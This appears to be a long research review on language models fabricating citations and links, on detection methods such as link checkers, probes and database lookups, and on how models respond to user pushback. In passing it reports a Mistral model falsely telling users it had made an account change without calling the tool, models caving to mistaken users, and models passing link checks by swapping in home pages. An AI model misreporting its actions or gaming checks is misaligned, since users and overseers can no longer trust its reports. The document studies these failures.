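A test on harder questions also found low rates of broken links. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) built a research agent and ran it with 14 models, taking some of the questions from the benchmark that Rao and colleagues used. They counted a link as failed even if the site had only blocked the request. With GPT-5.4, only one of 2,159 link checks failed. With Claude Opus 4.6, 97% of links worked, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 94% did. Older open models did worse, with 81% for Llama 4 Maverick.

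The newest model in either study is Grok 4.3, released in May 2026, so these figures don't cover GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. If newer products still copy addresses from search results, their rates should be similar or lower, but that is an inference.

### What a link checker achieves

Rao and colleagues also built a link checker called urlhealth. It is a short program that anyone can install, and a model can call it while writing an answer. For each address, the checker returns one of four verdicts, which PyPI's *urlhealth* page also lists:

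- *live*, if the page loads normally;
- *dead*, if the site returns a 404 error, meaning "not found", and the archive has a copy;
- *likely hallucinated*, if the site returns a 404 error and the archive has no copy;
- *unknown*, for any other error or a failed connection.

They gave the checker to three models and had them answer 435 of the ExpertQA questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 could search, check their links and replace bad ones as often as they wanted before finishing. Google's system did not allow search and an outside tool at the same time, so Gemini 2.5 Pro first wrote an answer and then checked it in a separate step. The table shows the share of non-resolving links, with the rates from the full question set for comparison:

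| Model | All 2,177 questions, no checker | 435 questions, no checker | 435 questions, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 8.5% | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.2% | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.4% | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The first two columns differ partly because they use different definitions. The larger test counted almost every kind of error as non-resolving, while the checker counts only 404 errors and puts the rest under "unknown". This narrower rule should lower the rate, as it did for Claude, so it can't explain why the rates for GPT-5.1 and Gemini rose. The 435 questions were the first that all three models completed, not a random sample, so they may have been harder. Rao and colleagues do not explain the increase.

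The improvement is large, but its exact size is uncertain. GPT-5.1's search returned about 46 links per question without the checker, and the model proposed 11 with it. For Claude, the number fell from 28 to 18. Part of the drop in dead links may therefore come from comparing everything the search returned with the shorter list the model cited.

In a second set of results with the checker, Rao and colleagues report that 2.4% of GPT-5.1's links were dead or likely hallucinated, rather than 0.6%. This set's percentages are shares of all the links the model proposed, which may include links it later removed. The 2.4% figure is still a big improvement on 16.0%.

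Links with the verdict "unknown" are a larger gap, making up 10% of Gemini's links and about 20% of the other two models'. Rao and colleagues opened 600 of these links in a real browser. They found that 11% were dead, and the rest worked or led to a paywall or a block. If that sample is representative, undetected dead links add one to two percentage points to each model's final rate, so the real rates with the checker would be about 1.5% to 3%, not below 1%.

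A link checker helps only if the model acts on the results. In an earlier trial with GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, 7.5% of the links in the final answers were still not live. The model called the checker but proposed the same flagged links again, much as a chatbot may repeat a false reference after a user complains. It kept 48 invented links through as many as 14 rounds of correction. A developer could avoid this by having the program delete flagged links automatically.

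The experiment measured only whether links worked, so it doesn't show whether the replacements were good sources. A model could pass the check by linking to a publisher's home page, as Grok 2 did in the Tow Center test, or by dropping a dead link and leaving the claim without a source. Researchers would have to compare the content of the cited pages before and after checking to find out whether the sources improve.

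### Working links that don't support the claim

Onweller and colleagues used a language model to read each cited page and judge whether it supported the facts in the sentence that cited it. Across the 11 leading commercial models, the share of checks in which the page supported the facts ranged from 39% to 77%. GPT-5.4 had only one failed link but scored 48%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 77%, although slightly more of its links failed.

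Onweller and colleagues' method may make the models look worse than they are. If a paragraph had one citation at the end, they applied that citation to every uncited sentence before it, even though it may have been intended for only some of them. The judge also marked claims as unsupported when it was uncertain about them.

Another audit, *DeepTRACE* (2025), measured how often citations pointed to a source that supported the statement. The rate was 79% for GPT-5's deep research mode and between 40% and 68% for three ordinary AI search engines. Sometimes a supporting page was among the sources, but the system cited a different one.

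*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, gives an example of each problem. One report said the UK competition authority had closed an investigation of Amazon in February 2024, but the link led to the authority's page on the case, which gives the closing date as November 3. Another report correctly said that Synopsys had agreed to buy Ansys for $35 billion, but its link did not work and had no archived copy. A link checker would have flagged only the second report, even though its claim was true.

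When an agent does more research, its links can still work but support a smaller share of its claims. Onweller and colleagues raised the number of times an agent could use its search tools from 2 to 150, and the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. At least 92% of the links worked at every setting. They think that models confuse facts from different pages when they have more material to combine. If so, a long report with dozens of working links may need more checking than a short answer with two.

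## Telling an invented reference from a real one

A user who doubts a reference may ask the chatbot whether it is real, as Steven Schwartz did in *Mata v. Avianca*. The same model generates the reply, using the same next-token calculation that produced the reference. The reply can help only if the model behaves differently for references it recalls and references it invents. Researchers have found such differences in how consistently models answer follow-up questions and in their internal activity. A model's stated confidence is much less reliable than either of these signs. Looking the reference up catches far more errors than asking the model.

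### Asking who wrote it

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, tested a check that needs no outside source. They took the idea from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and ask open questions. The researchers asked the model who wrote a paper, three times in separate conversations, rather than whether the paper existed. If the model learned the authors in training, its answers should agree. If the paper doesn't exist, the model has no authors to recall and is likely to name different people each time.

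The same model then estimated how much the lists overlapped, pair by pair, and the average overlap was the reference's score. The paper prints these three answers for the title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey":

- Mark Braverman, Ankit Garg, Denis Pankratov, Omri Weinstein
- Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra, Amit Sahai
- Anup Rao, Amir Yehudayoff

No name appears in more than one list, so all three pairs have an overlap of 0%. The score is therefore 0%, and the check would class the title as invented. If the third answer had repeated the second, one pair would have overlapped fully and the other two not at all, for a score of 33%. Three identical answers would score 100%.

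Agrawal and colleagues ran the check on 1,000 computer science titles from each of six models. They counted a title as real if a web search found the exact phrase. By that measure, GPT-4 invented 47% of its titles. In random samples of GPT-4's titles, 26 of 30 invented ones scored 0% on the check, while 19 of 30 real ones scored 100%.

Researchers often measure how well a score separates two groups with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen invented reference gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen real one. Suppose two invented references have suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two real ones have 0.6 and 0.2. The invented reference scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives about 0.5. Because the AUROC doesn't depend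 on any particular cutoff, a user can't tell from it what share of invented references a given cutoff would catch.

For GPT-4, the authorship question had an AUROC of 0.88. Asking directly whether the paper existed in ten separate conversations and counting the yeses did just as well, at 0.89. The authorship question did better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, and neither question worked well for the smaller Llama models. So a direct question can be informative, but a single "yes" like the one Schwartz received is weaker evidence than the share of yeses in ten conversations.

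The check can pass an invented reference and fail a real one. GPT-4 invented the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and then named Hillier and Lieberman as its authors all three times. They wrote a real textbook called *Introduction to Operations Research*, so the false title led the model to the same likely names every time. Among real titles from ChatGPT, 8 of 30 scored 0%. Niimi's results suggest that a model can produce a real title without being able to name its authors. The check also ignores other details, so a reference with the right title but another paper's DOI would pass.

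Agrawal and colleagues said their methods were only partly reliable and too expensive to be practical. They also acknowledged that checking references against a bibliographic index would detect invented ones more accurately.

### Signals inside the model

Naboulsi's main experiment compared models before and after post-training. He also looked for a sign of fabrication inside one of those models, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1. At each layer, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers. Naboulsi averaged the lists from a middle layer over the tokens of each citation, then tested whether a simple classifier could tell real citations from fabricated ones using only these averages.

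Naboulsi trained the first classifier on 4,026 general statements, half of them true and half false. It had an AUROC of 0.95 on other statements of the same kind, but only 0.43 on 4,587 citations from the model's own answers. That is no better than chance. When he trained 20 more classifiers on randomly shuffled labels, their AUROCs on the citations ranged from 0.40 to 0.63. What the first classifier had learned about false statements did not carry over to fabricated citations.

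He trained a second classifier on about half of the citations and tested it on the rest, which came from different questions. It scored 0.89. To check whether the classifier was just detecting hard questions, he used how often the base model had cited anything in answer to each question as a rough measure of difficulty. A classifier built on this measure scored only 0.52.

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter model. They trained a separate classifier to detect errors in each part of a reference: the authors, title, year, venue and DOI. Each classifier had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.92 on its own part, but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others, so a signal that the authors are wrong reveals almost nothing about whether the title is. They also found a small set of individual units that made errors more common when amplified and less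 common when suppressed.

None of this shows that a model knows which of its citations are false, and Naboulsi rejects that conclusion. His classifier needed thousands of labeled citations to find a pattern that accompanies fabrication. The test doesn't show that the model uses this pattern when it writes, or could report it to a user who asked. He also had to use a compressed copy of the model and lacked the computing power to repeat the test on the 70-billion-parameter model he had planned to study.

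Some of what Naboulsi's classifier detected may also be the way fabricated citations are written. Naser built a classifier that uses only the text of a reference, with 27 features such as title length and number of authors. It reached an AUROC of 0.88 without access to a model's internal activity. In his data, 5% of the citations he classed as hallucinated contained "et al.", compared with 22% of the verified ones. The two experiments used different models and citations, so their similar scores are only weak evidence that the classifiers detected the same thing.

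Naser suggests using his classifier as a quick first filter before a database search. It did less well on models left out of its training data, averaging 0.83 and falling to 0.67 for Kimi K2.5. About 58% of the training citations he labeled as hallucinated had fallen just short of his matching threshold, and nearly all of these probably refer to real works, so the classifier learned largely from corrupted references rather than fabricated ones. Because it uses only how a reference is written, it will also miss a fabricated reference with a typical title and a long author list.

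### Stated confidence

Users can ask a model how confident it is, though they can't inspect its internal activity. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, recorded the stated confidence of three freely available models in July 2026. The 120 questions, each written in both English and Arabic, concerned the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and its Saudi counterpart. Some asked which article covers a particular matter, and others asked about rules that the law does not contain. The models could always answer that no such article existed or that they were unsure. Limits on the free services reduced the planned 720 answers to 372.

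When a matching article existed, the models named it 94% to 100% of the time for the GDPR but only 7% to 40% of the time for the Saudi law. The language of the question made little difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, mean confidence was 0.91 for the citations that Alrajeh classed as fabricated and 0.95 for correct answers. A user who rejected every answer with a confidence below 0.8 would have caught only about 9% of the fabricated citations.

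Alrajeh counts any wrong article as a fabrication, and the models typically cited articles that exist. On answerable questions about Saudi law, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of the right one, and the most common error was being off by one. This fits partial recall, in which the model has learned roughly where a rule appears but not its exact number. The models also repeated certain wrong citations, citing Article 13, on the duty to inform people, 12 times and Article 7, on consent, 10 times, even in answer to questions that no article addresses.

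The chatbots did worst on deadlines that appear only in the regulations implementing the Saudi law. In six of nine answers, they attributed such a deadline to an article of the law itself. Saudi Arabia has repealed Article 32, but two of four answers about it still described what it supposedly required.

In small models, higher stated confidence can even be a sign that an answer is fabricated. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, asked four small models how sure they were of their answers to general questions, including some about things that don't exist. The AUROC was between 0.28 and 0.36, meaning the models tended to state higher confidence in fabrications than in correct answers.

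Mason and Anand also estimated uncertainty from how widely the model spread its probabilities over possible next tokens, rather than by asking the model. Across all questions, a wider spread was a sign of fabrication, with an AUROC of 0.76. For citations, however, the spread was narrower for fabricated ones than for real ones. The two methods measure different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the scattered author lists that Agrawal and colleagues found. Much of a citation is standard formatting, which a model can predict easily whether or not the work exists. Mason and Anand conclude that citations need to be checked against an outside source.

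### Agreement between models and repeated runs

Naser proposes two filters that don't need a database. Like the authorship question, both are based on the assumption that models repeat what they have learned and vary what they make up. The first keeps a title only if several models give it in response to the same prompt. Of the titles that only one of his ten models gave, 16.5% matched a real work, compared with 87.4% of titles from two models and 95.6% of titles from three or more.

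The second filter runs the same prompt three times on one model. Of the titles that appeared in only one run, 28.6% matched a real work, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared in at least two.

These figures may be too favorable, because Naser does not say whether he excluded the prompts that supplied a list of real papers. If he included them, some of the agreement comes from copying the same list.

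Both filters compare titles, so they miss errors in other details. Under Naser's scoring, a reference with an exact title and the right year counts as real, even if every author is wrong.

Checking for agreement also misses errors that recur. Models trained on much the same web pages can learn the same false reference, and one model can make the same likely guess on every run, as GPT-4 did with Hillier and Lieberman. Agreement between closely related models is weaker evidence that a reference is real. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano shared 54% of their combined titles, while most pairs of models shared 15% to 25%.

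The filters also discard some real works. About one in six of the titles that only one model gave was real, and a user who requires agreement between models loses all of these real works. They probably include many lesser-known papers, which a specialist may need most.

### Looking the reference up

A lookup compares the reference with an outside record, so it doesn't depend on what the model has learned. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) criticizes several commercial checkers for labeling references only as real or fake, without identifying which detail is wrong. Databases can also be incomplete. In a sample of 50 citations, Naboulsi's automatic database check agreed with his own judgment only 46% of the time. Adding a language model with web search raised agreement to 96%. But 88% of the sample was real, so approving every citation would have produced 88% agreement.

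Tong, Nie and Zhang (2026), in *CITEANCHOR*, describe a more elaborate checker, released in October 2026. It works in four steps:

1. It extracts the title, authors, identifier, venue and year, and decides whether the reference is to a paper, a book or a web resource.
2. It follows any identifier and searches databases suited to that type of source. It uses Google only if these produce no plausible match.
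3. It marks each detail as a match, a conflict or missing. A gap in a database record does not count against the reference.
4. Fixed rules decide the clear cases, about 80% of the total, and a language model decides the rest.

When CiteAnchor rejects a reference, it also tries to find the real work behind it. It withholds a correction if no single work fits.

Tong and colleagues tested it on 3,356 citations from real papers, of which 467 were fabricated or had substantial errors. The table compares it with CiteAudit, an earlier checker, and with a language model that had no access to outside records:

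| Method | Bad citations caught, of 467 | Valid citations flagged, of 2,889 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no lookup | 120 | 54 |
| CiteAudit with GPT-5.6 Luna | 361 | 120 |
| CiteAudit with Gemini 3 Flash | 444 | 149 |
| CiteAnchor with GPT-5.6 Luna | 378 | 54 |

GPT-5.6 Luna caught about a quarter of the bad citations by itself and about four fifths as part of CiteAnchor, with the same number of false alarms. The gap suggests how much more a user gains from looking up a citation than from asking a model's opinion. The model had not written these citations, so the test doesn't show how well a model judges its own references. The whole run cost about $12, or less than half a cent per citation.

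A flag from CiteAnchor is more likely to be correct when a larger share of the references are bad. Suppose a chatbot working from memory supplies 100 references and half are bad. At the rates in the table, CiteAnchor would catch about 40 of the 50 bad ones and wrongly flag one valid reference. If instead 27 of 10,000 published references were fabricated, in line with Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central, it would catch about 22 and wrongly flag about 186 valid ones. Most of its flags would then be false alarms, and a person would have to review them.

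Every detail of a citation needs checking because one match can be misleading. One citation in the test had the title of a real paper on molecules, but seven of its ten listed authors were not among the paper's 13. CiteAudit accepted it, while CiteAnchor flagged the authors and supplied the correct record. Another citation was for a survey that does not exist. CiteAudit accepted it too, because a web page had reproduced the citation. CiteAnchor rejected it after finding that its identifier belonged to a different paper.

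Tong and colleagues examined 39 arXiv identifiers from bad citations that they could not trace to any single real work. Of these identifiers, 35 opened a real paper with a different title from the one cited. A program that checks only whether links work, like the one Rao and colleagues built, would probably have passed all 35.

CiteAnchor still missed 89 bad citations. Its test included few books or web pages and overrepresented computing, so it may do worse on those sources and in other fields. It also doesn't check whether a work supports the claim that cites it. Alrajeh recommends looking up every cited article in the official text of the law before showing it to a user. This would catch article numbers that aren't in the law and, if the text is current, repealed articles. But a wrong citation of Article 13 would pass because that article exists, unless someone also compared its wording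 with the claim.

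## What a complaint changes within a conversation

Many users tell the chatbot when they look up a reference and find that it is false. The model's parameters stay fixed outside training, so the complaint changes only the text the model continues. After "that link is broken", the model is more likely to apologize or offer a different link.

A complaint doesn't help the model recall anything new, but it can supply information. A complaint like "That link is broken" points out a problem but doesn't give the right address. If the user pastes the publisher's record of the paper, the model can copy the correct details from it.

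### How a chatbot can reply

A chatbot can respond to a complaint about a reference in five main ways:

- It can give another reference from memory, which depends on the same recall that produced the false one.
- It can search the web, if the product allows this, and cite what it finds.
- It can retract the reference, with or without the claim that the reference was meant to support.
- It can decline to give another reference.
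- It can defend the original.

A chatbot's retraction doesn't reliably predict what it will offer next, as a published conversation from 2023 shows. In *Les androïdes rêvent-ils de références fictives ?*, Las-Vergnas (2023) asked ChatGPT for ten scholarly references in French on new teaching methods. When he asked how many were real, ChatGPT apologized and answered that all of them were fictitious examples. He then asked for a list on the sociology of social networks. ChatGPT supplied ten more references without any warning, although its earlier admission was still in the conversation. When he asked how many of these were real, it apologized again and said they were all fictitious too.

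The second retraction was too broad, since the list began with Dominique Cardon's *La démocratie Internet*, a real book published in 2010. ChatGPT also told Las-Vergnas that none of the references it gave could be considered real. His test on six topics contradicts this, since on average 90% of the French references were fictitious but only 27% of the English ones were.

In another conversation, Las-Vergnas asked ChatGPT for more information about a book it had recommended. He had not questioned whether the book existed, but ChatGPT replied that it was fictitious. ChatGPT then said it could not create fictitious works, but agreed when he suggested that it made up titles as examples. He concludes that such explanations are only likely answers to the question and don't reveal how the system works.

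Asking for a correction can also produce another false reference. In *ChatGPT*, an editorial in a psychiatry journal, Emsley (2023) describes asking the chatbot for studies on how antipsychotic drugs affect the thalamus, a part of the brain. He could not trace three of the five references. When he told ChatGPT to check one of the incorrect references, it replied with an apology and a "correct" version, but both that version and the third attempt were also wrong.

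Newer models apologize less automatically, but an apology is still a poor guide to the rest of the reply. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 210 questions on subjects such as health, law and history. They then challenged the answers in several ways, including attacks on the evidence such as "That's baseless". In the 32,340 replies, the models kept their original claim 65% of the time, softened it 18% of the time, dropped it 15% of the time and replaced it 1.5% of the time. They apologized in 33% of replies, and in 59% of those they kept the original claim.

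These categories don't depend on whether the original answer was right, so keeping a claim may be good or bad. If a user complains about a broken link, the chatbot may be right to keep the claim and replace only the link. The test doesn't show how often a chatbot would look for a better source, because the models in it could not search. Two human labelers agreed on the category of only 69% of the replies they both read, so the split between softening and keeping a claim is rough.

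### How much a complaint should lower confidence

A complaint is evidence that a reference is false if users complain about false references more often than about real ones. The following numbers are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose that 70% of a chatbot's references are real, and that users complain about 90% of the false ones and 10% of the real ones. Out of 100 references, users then complain about 27 of the 30 false ones and 7 of the 70 real ones. The chance that a reference is real after a complaint is

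P(real | complaint) = (0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.07 / 0.34 ≈ 21%

The complaint lowers the chance that the reference is real from 70% to about 21%. That is a good reason to stop relying on the reference until someone checks it, but 7 of the 34 complaints are mistaken, so a chatbot that retracted every reference after a complaint would withdraw seven real works.

The result depends on how selective users are. If a user asks "are you sure?" about every reference, the question carries no information and the chance that the work is real stays at 70%. A complaint about a broken link carries some information, but it isn't conclusive because real works can have bad links too. If links fail for 90% of false references and 30% of real ones, and users complain about every failed link, a complaint lowers the chance to 44%. Searching for the title would make more sense than assuming that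 the work doesn't exist.

Repeated failures provide further evidence, as a second illustration shows. Suppose nothing is known about how often a model gives real references on a topic. One way to represent this is a *uniform prior*, which treats every success rate p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The expected chance that the next reference is real is then 1/2. Each failure makes low values of p more plausible. After three failures, the probability density for p is 4(1 − p)³, and its average is

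∫₀¹ p · 4(1 − p)³ dp = 1/5

More generally, after n failures and no successes, the expected chance is 1/(n + 2):

| Failures in a row | Expected chance that the next reference is real |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/5 |

A user in Emsley's position would therefore expect a fourth attempt from memory to succeed about one time in five. If a real reference earns one point and a false one loses one point, another attempt would lose 0.6 points on average, so declining would be better. A search would be better still, because it doesn't depend on what the model has memorized. So repeated complaints should change the kind of help a chatbot offers, not just the title it gives.

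Three failures would matter less if the model had often succeeded before. If it had already given seven real references and three false ones on the topic, the same method puts the chance that the next one is real at 8/12, or 67%. Three more failures would lower it only to 8/15, or 53%. The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but a model tends to give well-known works first, so later attempts may be less reliable than the calculation suggests.

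A language model isn't programmed to do this arithmetic. It may have learned in training that a complaint is usually followed by an apology and a corrected item. If so, it is likely to offer another confident reference, however many have already failed. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether models respond sensibly to complaints.

### When pushback corrects more errors than it causes

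Most experiments on pushback use questions with a known answer, and the main ones from 2026 don't involve requests for references. They show how models respond to objections in general, so their results apply to references only by analogy.

*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) measured both the harm and the benefit of a vague objection. Lee gave four small open models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) multiple-choice questions with four options. After each answer, the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could then write a reply before giving its final answer. Lee counted how often a model abandoned a right answer ("caving") and how often it corrected a wrong one.

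The length of the reply made a large difference. Lee compared a limit of 96 tokens, or roughly 70 words, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. MMLU and ARC are two widely used sets of exam questions:

| Model and questions | Token limit | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
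| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 points |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 points |

Pushback left accuracy about the same or lowered it slightly when replies were short. When the models had room to reason, they corrected many more of their errors, while how often they gave up correct answers changed much less. A test that cuts replies short can therefore make a model look more sycophantic than it is.

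Whether pushback helps overall also depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. If a is the share of answers that were right, c the correction rate and k the caving rate, the change in accuracy is

Δ = (1 − a)·c − a·k

Pushback raises a model's accuracy when its initial accuracy, a, is below c/(c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers it corrects after pushback and k is the share of right answers it changes to wrong ones. For Qwen3-4B on MMLU with long replies, this break-even point is 0.432/(0.432 + 0.136), or 76%. The model started at 66%, so its accuracy rose. OLMo-2 7B started at 77% on the ARC questions, above its break-even point of 74%, and lost 1.2 points, although a loss that small could be due to chance.

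Models probably correct wrong references much less often than wrong exam answers. On a four-option exam question, a model that replaces a wrong answer with one of the other three at random will be right a third of the time, but a random change to a title will almost never produce a real paper. Reasoning can also help a model work out an exam answer, but not page numbers it never stored.

Suppose that a model working from memory replaces 5% of false references with real ones after a complaint, and replaces 10% of real references with false ones. Complaints then increase the number of real references only if fewer than 33% of the references users complain about are real. If 70% of the model's references are real and the user objects to all of them, the share of real references falls by 5.5 points. If users are as selective as in the earlier example, only 21% of the references they complain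 about are real, and that share rises by about 2 points after the complaints. Complaints can thus improve the references of a model that corrects few errors, but only if users complain mainly about false ones.

Lee's models also had to choose an answer every time. A chatbot can decline to answer, so it can drop a false reference without finding a real one to replace it.

### When a model can't check the objection

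*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) studied what makes a model give way, testing eight models with reasoning turned off on 200 questions and problems. The model first answered without pressure, and the user then pushed a particular answer in each of the next three messages. For questions with a known answer, the pushed answer was wrong. In one of the 13 conditions, the user only repeated the claim. In the others, the user added either a bad argument, such as an appeal to authority, or an emotional appeal.

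The main factor in whether models adopted a user's wrong answer was how easily they could check it. By the last message, they had adopted the wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations about well-established facts. On logic puzzles, the rate was 6.4% when a single clue could rule out the user's answer, but 48% when the model had to combine 12 or 16 clues.

Models rarely gave up answers they could work out for themselves. On the harder puzzles, they adopted the user's answer in 3.5% of conversations when they could reliably solve the puzzle and 35.5% when they couldn't. When Yang and colleagues retested two of the models with reasoning at its maximum, the models solved nearly all the harder puzzles and never adopted a wrong answer on them.

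A chatbot without search similarly has no easy way to check a user's claim that an obscure paper is fake, so it may well accept the claim. It should be less likely to do so for a famous paper, which it can recall as a well-established fact. More reasoning would probably help less with references than with puzzles, because a puzzle contains everything needed to solve it. In the recall tests by Smith and colleagues, reasoning did not reliably improve references. Search would let the model check such claims easily, although Yang and colleagues did not test models with search.

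The type of pressure mattered little. Models adopted the user's answer in 15.0% of conversations after plain repetition, 13.2% after emotional appeals and 12.9% after bad arguments. In 84% of the cases where a model had adopted the user's answer by the end, it did so right after the first push.

Repeating an objection adds no evidence, so it shouldn't move the model any further. But if a user reports three failed references, each failure is new evidence and should lower confidence again, as in the calculation above. None of these pushback experiments tested whether models respond to that kind of evidence.

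### Justified and mistaken complaints

A model that rarely changes its answer when users object may be resisting mistaken objections, or it may be ignoring all objections. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) tested for the difference in *Correction or Manipulation?* by applying the same pressure to right and wrong answers. They first asked each of seven models every question several times and kept the questions that the model answered consistently. The user then pushed the correct answer if the model had been wrong, and a wrong answer if it had been right.

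The user simply disagreed, claimed expertise, cited a textbook or repeated the demand. The pressure grew stronger over three messages in some conversations, while in others the user repeated the same statement up to five times. A control message only asked the model to double-check its answer.

Most of the models accepted valid corrections, but they also gave in to mistaken users. Five of the seven models adopted the right answer in at least 79% of conversations when the user was right. When the user was wrong, Llama 3.3 70B gave in at least 96% of the time, DeepSeek-V3.2 55% to 97%, and three small Mistral models 53% to 81%, depending on the kind of pressure. The two versions of GPT-6 Luna, the newest models in the test, gave in at most 25% of the time.

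Basta and colleagues combined the two rates into a measure of how well a model distinguishes right users from wrong ones:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is how often the model gives in when the user is right, and F is how often it does so when the user is wrong. z converts a percentage into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A model that gives in to 80% of users who are right and 20% of users who are wrong has a d′ of about 1.7. A model that gives in to 97% and 88% has a d′ of only about 0.7, although it accepts more valid corrections. The GPT-6 models scored between 1.5 and 1.8, while DeepSeek and the Mistral models stayed below 0.9. Llama gave in so often that its score is not very informative.

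When users supported their disagreement by naming a textbook without quoting it, five of the seven models gave in more readily than they did to plain disagreement, and four became worse at telling right users from wrong ones. The textbook was real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong. A fabricated reference can therefore do damage both when a chatbot gives it to a user and when a user repeats it to a chatbot as evidence.

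A user who calls a real paper fake may get an apology and a retraction, particularly from an older or smaller model. A neutral request to double-check is safer but corrects fewer errors. Given such a request, models changed 0% to 21% of their right answers and 3% to 40% of their wrong ones. For a reference, "please search for this title" is probably better than a complaint or a request to double-check, because it asks the model to look for the paper rather than give an opinion.

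The models may do worse on references than on these questions. Basta and colleagues tested only answers that a model gave consistently, but models often change the details of an invented reference each time they are asked about it. The user in their test also always proposed another answer, which someone with a broken link usually cannot do.

A chatbot's statement that it checked something does not prove that it did. In a second experiment, the models worked as customer-support agents that could change an account's email address with a software tool. One of the small Mistral models told 20% of verified users that it had made the change when it had never called the tool. A chatbot could similarly claim to have checked a link it never opened, so users should look for a record of the search.

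Models seem to be getting better at resisting mistaken users. Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, put 60 models from 13 developers through scripted conversations of four user messages. In one, a user who claimed to teach mathematics insisted that 5 × 9 is 54. In others, users asked for a false document or wanted encouragement for a risky plan. Newer and more capable models gave way less often. The correlation between how often models gave way and their score on a general index of capability was −0.64 in the first group of conversations and −0.69 in the second, where −1 would mean that a more capable model always gave way less.

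Parikh measured only whether models kept a position he had decided they should keep, so his test can't show whether newer models are also better at accepting justified complaints. A model that resists complaints will keep a citation to a real paper when a user wrongly disputes it, but it might also keep a citation to an invented one.

### Evidence from references

In the closest controlled test of complaints about references, a program took the place of the user. Rao and colleagues built a link checker that flagged each model's failed links and let the model try again. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged about four rounds of correction, GPT-5.1 two and a half, and Gemini 2.5 Pro one and a half. Almost no detectable dead links remained, although the much smaller GPT-5 nano kept proposing links that had already been flagged.

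Unlike most users' complaints, these messages each concerned one specific address and followed an actual check, and two of the three models receiving them could search for a replacement whenever they needed one. The results suggest that a precise, justified complaint can work well when a model has the tools to act on it. They don't show what happens after a vague or mistaken complaint, or after any complaint to a chatbot working from memory.

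When a reference changes after a complaint in a long conversation, the complaint may not be the only cause. In *Citation Drift*, Ram (2025) uses the title term for references that change, disappear or become fabricated over many exchanges. A good experiment would compare each conversation with one of the same length in which the user asks for a second reference without complaining. It would also include complaints about real papers, and record how often the chatbot searched, declined, or gave a real reference.

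### Taking a complaint back

A user may call a paper fake and then find it in a library catalogue. Telling the chatbot that the paper exists may not undo the complaint's effect, because the earlier messages are still in the text the model works from.

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested this with seven open models of up to 14 billion parameters and two sets of 500 multiple-choice questions, which makes 14 pairs of a model and a question set. In each conversation, the user insisted more and more strongly on a wrong answer. Shnaidman then tried different ways of undoing the pressure and measured the probability that the model gave to each option. He counted a pair as restored only if the model's behavior had returned almost exactly to what it was without the pressure:

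| What happened after the pressure | Pairs restored, of 14 |
|---|---|
| The user asked the model to ignore the pressure | 2 |
| The user admitted being wrong | 2 |
| A system instruction warned that the user may have been wrong | 2 |
| The user asked the model to verify the answer | 3 |
| A neutral summary replaced the conversation | 11 |
| A factual restatement of the task replaced the conversation | 12 |
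| The program deleted the pressure | 14 |

Retracting the pressure could help even when it didn't meet this strict standard. For Qwen2.5-7B on questions about common misconceptions, pressure raised the average probability of the user's wrong answer from 10% to 93%, and a request to ignore the pressure brought it back to 11%. For a smaller model on harder questions, the probability rose from 9% to over 92% and fell back only to 73%.

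In the five pairs where pressure had the strongest lasting effect, the wrong answer's probability stayed 46 percentage points above normal when the whole conversation remained. Removing the most forceful message reduced the excess to 41 points, and removing the two most forceful messages reduced it to 28. The excess disappeared only when all the pressure was removed.

The conversations also contained the model's own replies, many of which probably agreed with the user. Shnaidman therefore can't tell how much of the lasting effect came from the user's claims and how much from the model staying consistent with its earlier replies. Either could matter after a mistaken complaint about a reference, because the conversation then contains the user's claim that the paper is fake and, often, the chatbot's apology for citing it.

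Adding good evidence worked almost as well as deleting the pressure. When Shnaidman kept the pressure but added a block of trusted information, accuracy rose from 37% to 93%, and the share of answers that followed the user's wrong claim fell from 41% to 4%. He built that information from the answer key, so these results are closer to a best case than to what a search would achieve. A publisher's record of a disputed paper is fairly close to answer-key information, though, because it settles whether the paper exists.

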